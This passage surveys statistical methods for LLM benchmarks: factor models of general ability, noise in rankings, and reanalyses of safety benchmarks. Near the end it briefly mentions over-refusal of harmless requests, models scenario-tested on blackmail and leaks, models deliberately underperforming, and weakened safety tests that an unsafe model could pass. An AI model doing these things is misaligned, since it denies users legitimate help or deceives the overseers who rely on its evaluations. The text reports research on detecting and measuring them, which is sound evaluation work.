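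B′ = log((B − c) / (1 − B))

Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model to the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, with and without the transformation and with and without size. The table gives each version's RMSEA and the largest factors' shares of the common variance. RMSEA is a common measure of misfit, for which values up to 0.10 are acceptable and up to 0.06 excellent.

| Scores | Size included | Misfit (RMSEA) | Largest factors |
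|--|--|--|--|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Transforming the scores seems to have split the dominant factor. In the table, the factor had already split in the version with transformed scores and no size, and adding size barely changed the shares. Kearns instead concludes that the factor was a stand-in for size and that including size showed it to be illusory.

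Including size did improve the AIC and BIC. On the transformed scores, the AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743, a large improvement for five extra parameters. Size clearly helps to explain the scores, but it would also do so if it contributed to a real general ability.

An earlier step in Kearns's analysis tests the size explanation more directly. The average rank correlation among the 19 subtasks was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. If size explained all of the correlation, the average should have fallen to about zero.

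The remaining 0.48 is close to what a single ability would predict. Suppose one ability accounts for 64% of the variance in every subtask, which gives the correlation of 0.64. Size explained 47% of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor, so suppose it explains 47% of this ability too. Removing size would then leave a correlation of

(0.64 × 0.53) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.47) = 0.48 or 0.49

This is only a rough check, because Kearns used rank correlations and curved fits. Thomson's explanation, overlapping skills, would also pass it if increasing model size improved many of those skills at once. Parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of training data, which might explain some of the rest.

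Kearns then compared how well the structured model, the observational scaling law and model size alone predicted scores on a held-out subtask. Each round left out one subtask and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relationship between those abilities and the held-out subtask using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error on the transformed scale, averaged over the 19 subtasks, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone.

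The structured model's lead over the observational scaling law is not reliable. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637. A more sensitive test, which compares the two methods subtask by subtask, still gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, about working out when events could have happened, accounts for 70% of the difference. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the scaling law. The methods also differed in whether they transformed the scores before estimating abilities, so even a clear lead wouldn't have shown that including size was the cause.

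Both methods did far better than size alone, which matters more for interpreting the general factor. A model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about it that its parameter count doesn't.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to compare many models of similar size from the same few months, preferably from different developers. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window for a practical reason too, since buyers choose among current models. Correlations will be lower in such a group partly because the models are more alike, so a drop alone doesn't disprove a general ability. The test also needs about 56 unrelated models to reliably tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.3, many more than Krakauer had in any period.

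Training experiments could provide stronger evidence. A researcher could train two models of the same size on the same data, give one of them extra mathematics training, and test both on every benchmark. Suppose mathematics, coding and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the general factor, and the extra training raises mathematics by 0.45 standard deviations. If the whole gain came through one general ability, coding should rise by 0.40 and law by 0.35. If the benchmarks only share skills, coding might rise while law stays the same. A single experiment wouldn't settle the question, because the extra training might improve something that only the mathematics benchmark measures. But if many different kinds of training never raised the benchmarks in proportion to their loadings, the case for one ability would be weak. Removing a subject from the training data would similarly test the shared-data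 explanation. These experiments are affordable with small models, though large ones may behave differently.

A third option is to test predictions on new tasks. Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Linear methods predicted better with several factors, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with a single number. A single number therefore contains most of the information useful for prediction, but Spearman and Thomson would both expect that, because the eleven benchmarks included other tests of the same kind of work.

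A better test would predict scores on new tasks that share fewer and fewer skills with the old ones. If there is one general ability, the predictions should stay accurate for any task that depends heavily on it, but if there are only overlapping skills, the predictions should get worse as the overlap shrinks. Haznitrama and colleagues took a step toward this test by giving visual puzzles to ten models, but that is too few models to decide between the two theories.

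## Measuring how much of a ranking is noise

One model can rank above another for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as the choice of questions, randomness in its answers, or the prompt and test setup. On open leaderboards, two models with the same architecture can score differently because different people trained them. This difference is real, but it can mislead someone comparing architectures.

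### Sampling error

If a model gets a share p of N items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a score of 80% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

With one answer per item, this figure includes two kinds of random error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Their variances add up. Suppose a model always gets half the items right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right, so it averages 80%. The variance between items is 0.04 and the average variance within an item is 0.12, which sum to the 0.16 in the formula. On 200 items, the choice of questions contributes a standard error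 of 1.4 points and the variation in answers contributes 2.4 points. Averaging ten answers per item would cut the total from 2.8 points to 1.6, but no number of answers would bring it below 1.4.

Testers who run a benchmark several times and report the spread are measuring only prediction noise, the randomness in a model's answers. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench for this. Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the total noise much. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

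Two models usually answer the same items, which makes a comparison more precise. Suppose they score 80% and 75% on the same 200 items. If we treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 points and the five-point gap would be unconvincing. But if the first model got 12 items right that the second got wrong, and the second got two right that the first got wrong, the standard error is only 1.8 points and the gap is 2.7 times as large. If the models had instead disagreed on 50 items, 30 to 20, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. We need the item-level results to distinguish these cases.

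Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way and found a handy regularity. With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to that of a single model's score. Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 items, show how much better analysis can achieve when models score around 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
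|--|--|--|
| Scores treated as separate samples, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate samples, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Compared item by item, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Compared item by item, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much because the noise left after the models' shared noise cancels is mostly prediction noise. In one pair of training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

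These figures assume the items are independent. If 200 items come from 40 passages with five questions each, and results within a passage correlate at 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models. It reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for clusters, including repeated answers to one item. Wang's measurements don't include this correction, and they cover only benchmarks with right or wrong answers.

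### Prompts and test setups

Adding more items won't fix error caused by the way they are all worded. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven small open models eight tasks in their original wording and in many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. The effect varied by model. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered Llama 3B's score but raised Qwen 7B's, so it could change their order. Jo and Wilson found similar bias in GPT-4.1. They recommend testing several wordings of every question, then estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their wordings.

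Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025) argue in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that hidden implementation choices cause much of the variability in model rankings, and they use IRT to reveal their effects. How far this applies to a given ranking depends on how its scores were collected. The 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores came from different harnesses, and a leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness avoids such gaps. That harness may still favour some models, but readers can't tell by how much from the leaderboard's scores alone.

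Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of scores among items, prompt variants, temperature, the choice of model and their interactions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, so a reported error of 2.8 points would become 4.7 to 7.1 points.

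### Generalizability theory

Messing's method comes from *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory splits the error part of a test score among named sources. The analyst first decides what to compare, such as AI systems. Differences between systems that persist across items and judges count as true variance. An item that is hard for every system doesn't affect their order, so its difficulty doesn't count as error in the ranking. The errors come from interactions, such as a judge who favours one system's style.

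*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks that AI judges mark. Two systems tested on the same items and judges must differ by about

1.96√(2σ²)

for the difference to be detectable, where σ² is the variance of the errors that affect the comparison. Suppose the interaction between systems and items has a variance of 0.12, and the one between systems and judges has a variance of 0.0009, equivalent to a typical bias of three points. With 200 items and one judge, σ² is 0.12/200 + 0.0009 = 0.0015, and the smallest detectable difference is 10.7 points. Using 2,000 items lowers it to 8.6, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 8.3. Three judges and the original 200 items would also bring it to 8.3.

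In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their data include 4,287 open models submitted by 13 March 2025 and about 88 million item responses. The six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the hardest level of MATH, IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and MuSR (reasoning that combines several pieces of information). The benchmark scores varied for these reasons:

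| Source | Share of variance |
|--|--|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment type (such as base, chat or merged) | 2% |
| Interactions among these | 27% |
| Unexplained | 15% |

The benchmark's share of the variance mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Models got 49% of BBH items right on average, but 12% of MATH items. These differences have little effect on the models' ranking because nearly all of them took all six benchmarks. Of the remaining variance, contributor accounts for about 15% and architecture for about 7%.

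We can also use these shares to estimate how reliable a ranking is. The generalizability coefficient is the true variance divided by the true plus error variance. If we count every stable difference in contributor, architecture and deployment type as true, the coefficient is 0.48 for a single benchmark. For the average of six benchmarks, it is between 0.61 and 0.85, depending on how much of the unexplained variance averages out. These coefficients apply to ranking combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment type. Two models in the same combination may be harder to separate.

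The "contributor" variable combines the Hugging Face account that submitted the model with whether the model or its base was later removed. It is a proxy for unknown differences in training data, computing budget and tuning. Hardy and colleagues point out that this variation is noise when comparing architectures but useful evidence when studying training methods. Contributor accounted for a larger share of the variance than architecture under three ways of grouping the models, but the 95% intervals from a Bayesian version of the analysis overlap heavily (3 to 13% for contributor and 2 to 10% for architecture). In a separate analysis of latent abilities that controlled for size and deployment type, contributor explained only 3% of the variance.

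### Testing six structures

*Confirmatory factor analysis* tests a structure the analyst specified in advance, whereas the factor analyses in earlier sections mostly searched for one. The analyst sets some loadings or correlations to zero, estimates the others, and checks how well the structure's predicted correlations match the observed ones.

A *bifactor model* has one general factor plus one for each benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' item-level version, a model's chance of answering an item from benchmark k correctly is

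P = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

where g is the model's general ability, sₖ is its ability specific to that benchmark, a₀ and aₖ are the item's discriminations on the two, and b is its difficulty. All the factors are uncorrelated. The GPQA factor, for example, holds whatever GPQA items share beyond general ability, which could be scientific knowledge or just a common format.

The six benchmarks have more than 20,000 items, too many to fit at once. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew small random sets of items from each benchmark 400 times, fitted the structures to each set and combined the results. A lower RMSEA means a better fit. AUC, measured on held-out data, is the chance that a structure gives a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one.

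| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|--|--|--|
| Six independent benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six benchmark factors that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the plain bifactor model because it did well on both measures and is easy to interpret. They had strong reason to reject independent factors, which leave out the correlations between benchmarks, but less reason to reject the two correlated structures. Six correlated factors need only nine more parameters than six factors that depend on a general one, so with thousands of models, overfitting alone seems unlikely to lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.73. The way Hardy and colleagues computed predictions for held-out data may partly explain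 the drop.

As a further check, the researchers shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted everything. The bifactor model's RMSEA rose only from 0.049 to 0.058, so a flexible structure fits fairly well even when its benchmark labels are meaningless.

All six structures left local dependence between items and generally underestimated how closely the benchmarks are related. A skill that none of the structures includes, such as following the required answer format, could link items across benchmarks in this way.

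### Size and the new ranking

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with model size, after allowing for deployment type and contributor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. The slopes for the benchmark-specific factors were smaller:

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability of the slope |
|--|--|--|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
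| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger models therefore do better on BBH mainly because they are better in general, while on MMLU-Pro they gain something beyond general ability, perhaps knowledge. IFEval depends much more on tuning. Using a chat template, which formats the input as a conversation, was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a fall of 1.03 in the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning, but the data are observational, and developers who use chat templates may differ in other ways.

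The paper contrasts the reliability of 0.97 for the general factor with 0.53 for a slope fitted to ordinary benchmark scores, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.53 reflects how much the slope varies across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. It varies so much that about one in seven slopes would be negative if they were normally distributed. The 0.97 comes from repeating the analysis on different samples of items, so it mostly shows that the choice of items hardly matters, and it doesn't show that size helps equally in every model family.

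Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order broadly similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models originally in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models originally in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. Of the models originally in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise, but the turnover is too large for random noise alone to explain. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with that correlation, about 20 of the 43 models should have stayed at the top. Something systematic must set the top models apart. They may have been tuned for particular benchmarks, which would raise their leaderboard average but not their general factor. Some of those gains could reflect real skills, such as following instructions well. The new ranking also adjusts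 for size, deployment type and contributor, so it measures something different from the leaderboard. The change in ranking is good evidence that the order at the top depends on how we combine the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the new order is correct.

The percentages may not apply elsewhere. The archived leaderboard had no closed commercial models, and the labels on its many retrained and merged entries are of unknown quality. Who contributed a model might matter much less, or mean something different, among a few dozen models from large companies. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and Hardy and colleagues leave open whether this also happens with data from AI models.

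### Signal and noise during training

A small amount of noise does little harm to a ranking if the models' scores are far apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore compared noise with the spread of scores on 30 benchmarks. They defined signal as the largest gap between any two models divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few training checkpoints divided by the average of those scores. If models range from 40% to 60% around an average of 50%, and a typical model's scores have a standard deviation of one point across checkpoints, the signal is 0.4, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio is 20.

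Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts how well a benchmark supports this decision, Heineman and colleagues used 25 datasets and checked how often two small models ranked in the same order as the corresponding larger ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with this agreement at 0.79, while signal or noise alone correlated with it only weakly. The 0.79 may be slightly too high, because they chose this definition of signal from about 20 options partly for its high correlation, though many of the others gave similar results.

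Improving the ratio also improved decisions. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, and dropping the other 41, raised agreement by 2.6 points over the full benchmark. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be there by chance, so a low ratio is only a weak sign of bad labels.

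The largest gains came from scoring models by the probability they give to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and agreement from 68% to 95%. Small models fail most MBPP problems, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which is better, but their probabilities still differ. Analysts can't use this method on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Heineman and colleagues' measure of noise also leaves out the choice of questions, since every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. A benchmark with a high ratio can therefore still have too few questions to support a general claim.

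### When to ignore a difference in rank

The gap in scores between two models matters more than the number of places between them, which means little by itself because dozens of models can fit within one percentage point. The table lists the gaps, in percentage points, that sampling error alone could easily produce between models scoring around 80% with one answer per item. The middle column uses Wang's rule of thumb.

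| Items | Models answered the same items | Models answered different items |
|--|--|--|
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A reader should ignore a difference in rank in any of these cases:

- The gap is smaller than the one in the table, unless an item-by-item comparison gives a smaller standard error. Hard tasks get no exemption. Wang notes that agent benchmarks often have under 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has under 100.
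- The same model, run twice, differs from itself by as much as the two models differ from each other.
- The order reverses under another reasonable prompt, harness or judge.
- The order reverses when one benchmark is left out of the average. The reader can then compare the models on the benchmarks that matter for the intended use.
- Someone picked the gap out of many. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would pass a 5% test by chance. A simple correction raises the threshold from about two standard errors to 3.65.
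- The claim is about architecture, but the models also differ in size or in who trained them.

Dismissing a difference as noise does not show that two models are equally good. A buyer checking whether a cheaper model is good enough should decide beforehand how large a drop in score is acceptable, say two points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. With 200 items and one answer per item, the interval extends about 5.5 points either side of the measured difference, so even two identical scores wouldn't rule out a drop of more than two points.

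## Reanalysing safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks test, for example, whether models refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth or avoid social bias. The methods used on capability benchmarks also work on safety results, but the estimates mean something different. To pass an item in HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, a model usually has to refuse. The θ estimated from such items measures a tendency to refuse, and a model that refused everything would get the highest value. A higher θ isn't always better, because the same tendency can make a model fail items in OR-Bench-Hard, which it passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful.

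A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it is incapable. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and it counts both refusals and failed attempts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on it. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest but had the second-lowest GPQA score. Its AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts.

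Some scoring rules even reward a model that gives the same answer every time. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right). Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

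F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Before analysing a safety benchmark, it helps to calculate what a model would score by always refusing or always giving the same label.

### Correlation with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They measured capability by the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance. They then calculated this component's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

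| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|--|--|--|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
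| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, noting that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They proposed that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and aim to keep it low. Developers should not claim safety progress from a benchmark whose scores rise with capability anyway.

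With only 26 models, the 0.40 threshold is imprecise, because a measured correlation of 0.40 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. WMDP scores correlate with capability about as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction, so they can't make a more capable model look safer. They may still measure little besides capability.

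A safety property can still matter when its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicine, their users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't. That conclusion doesn't settle whether a benchmark measures its property well.

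*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study. One reader, shash42, objected that more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety training, in which case the correlation would describe how companies happened to develop their models. adamk, one of the researchers, agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the models chosen, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will persist. Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a benchmark can correlate strongly with capability even if its scores barely change. A company could do little safetywashing with such a benchmark, because it would have no large gain to advertise.

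Later results support the worry about the choice of models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and safety partly by whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Capability and safety correlated at −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, though the difference could be due to chance. On R-Judge, the correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records a model labelled correctly fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. With the same 20 models, MMLU correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records. R-Judge would therefore pass the 0.40 rule with one measure and fail it with the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in agent tasks, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings.

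Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted an IRT model with several ability dimensions to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which ones were meant to test safety. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value (the dimension's sign is arbitrary). BBQ correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety, and WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. A tendency to refuse harmful requests therefore seems to be largely separate from capability, while scores on several other benchmarks presented as safety tests are closely tied to it. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

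### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for factors underlying performance on safety benchmarks. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, of which 5,067 were usable. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the estimated abilities of the 134 models with complete scores.

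| Benchmark | What it rewards | How answers are marked | Factor |
|--|--|--|--|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
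| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Automatic similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Text matching | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Some criteria supported keeping two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

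The third factor, "contextual harm", is the least convincing. It rests on the only two benchmarks marked by text matching, so it may partly reflect the marking method. One of them, AdvBench, consists of plainly harmful requests, which fit the name poorly. The truthfulness factor has a similar problem because it includes Do-Not-Answer, which is meant to test refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

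The evidence for refusal strictness is much stronger. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

Even HarmBench combines different tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published HELM results for 81 models. It began with four refusal datasets, but on three of them the models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, leaving too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, it compared a single ability with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The typical probability given to a held-out answer rose from 72% with the best one-ability model to 77% with three abilities. The copyright ability was the most clearly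 distinct, perhaps because reproducing a song depends on having memorised it. Ai2 also found that the copyright items were much less related to safety than the rest of HarmBench.

Stewart and colleagues also looked for items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability had different chances of passing. They found 13 when they matched models on one overall ability, but only one when they matched them separately on each of the three abilities. Much of the apparent difference between the companies may come from combining items that measure different abilities. However, matching on separate abilities could also have hidden real differences between the companies, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

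### What one safety score hides

Suppose two invented models, G and H, take two benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests refused, test 1 | Harmful requests refused, test 2 | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| G | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| H | 75% | 75% | 90% | 80% |

The averages are equal, but G refuses half of all harmless requests and H helps with a quarter of the harmful ones. A hospital and a children's homework service would probably weigh these faults differently. The tie also depends on including two nearly identical tests. Dropping one puts H ahead, 82.5% to 72.5%, and adding a third like them puts G ahead.

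The same cancellation appears in the real data. The pairwise correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to reproduce the models' ranking on the average of these benchmarks, and got a rank correlation of 0.79. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scoring, so that refusing raised all three scores, the rank correlation rose to 0.96.

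The reversed average measures strictness well but safety poorly, because refusing harmless requests now raises it. In a summary post also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers suggest checking whether a new benchmark measures a new ability and whether its scores correlate positively with the others before adding it to an average. When two benchmarks reward opposite behaviour, reporting their scores separately is clearer. Anyone who still needs a single number has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, which statistics can't determine.

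### Shorter safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each factor, using 75 items in all, or about 1.5% of the usable items. On models left out of the calibration, these tests had lower errors than random samples of the same size, by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. Careful selection improved rankings most for truthfulness, where the rank correlation with the full results was 0.83 (0.67 for random samples). The correlation was 0.94 for refusal strictness (0.90 for random samples). Selection made almost no difference for contextual harm, where the correlation was 0.89 (0.87 for random samples).

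Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, had earlier reanalysed results from six benchmarks, each covering 29 to 82 models. They lengthened an adaptive test until its ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 or more with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random sample |
|--|--|--|--|--|
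| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test cut 99.9% of the items. But a random sample of 38 items reached 0.93 and would cut 99.3%, so most of the saving comes from using any small sample. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached 0.90, while random samples reached it with about 556 items. Only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 items, which may explain the failure.

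HarmBench is the only benchmark in both studies, and the results differ. Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively selected items estimated the full score better than ten random ones. The second study used more models but only 296 HarmBench items, apparently excluding the 100 copyright ones. If those were included, a method that assumes one ability would tend to choose items that represent the full benchmark badly.

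Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models whose safety scores are nearly perfect. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because θ stretches small differences near 100%. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has failed one, so its θ depends heavily on a single answer.

Ai2 warns that someone could use item estimates to shorten a safety test by removing its most informative questions, producing a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. Publishing the selection rule along with the items would make this easier to detect.

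### Person-fit and changed models

A *person-fit statistic* measures how surprising a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The name comes from human testing, where an odd pattern may mean that someone cheated or answered carelessly. A common version, called l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the answers:

l = Σ[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of passing. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value at that ability, divided by its standard deviation. Strongly negative values mean the pattern is unlikely.

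Suppose a model's predicted chances of passing four items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it passes only the first two, l_z is 0.8. If it passes only the second and fourth, l_z is −2.8. Both patterns have the same score and, under the 1PL, the same θ, so you couldn't tell them apart from the score or the ability estimate.

This could help a customer who reaches a model through a company's API (a connection for software) and can't see whether the company has replaced it. The customer also needs earlier results to compare with, because if the replacement is another ordinary model, its answers may fit its own ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that 40 items would be enough to tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among their 134 models by ability on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities but differed on a median of 1,052 items.

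To use those differences, the researchers collected new answers from 16 API listings on 500 chosen items and matched them to stored answers. The matching correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Two listings gave answers so similar that they were probably the same model.

The method requires knowing how much an unchanged model's results vary between runs. Repeated runs of the same listing typically disagreed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where small changes in wording could alter the mark. One listing's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from those of two months earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected only 2.0% from resampling, so they conclude that the listing's behaviour had changed. The evidence looks weaker when compared with the typical 25%, so a customer in this position should repeat the test on a benchmark with more consistent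 marking.

Person-fit statistics can also help detect models that deliberately underperform on some items. However, the researchers tested only models prompted to change their behaviour, and models trained to do so may be harder to detect.

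## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

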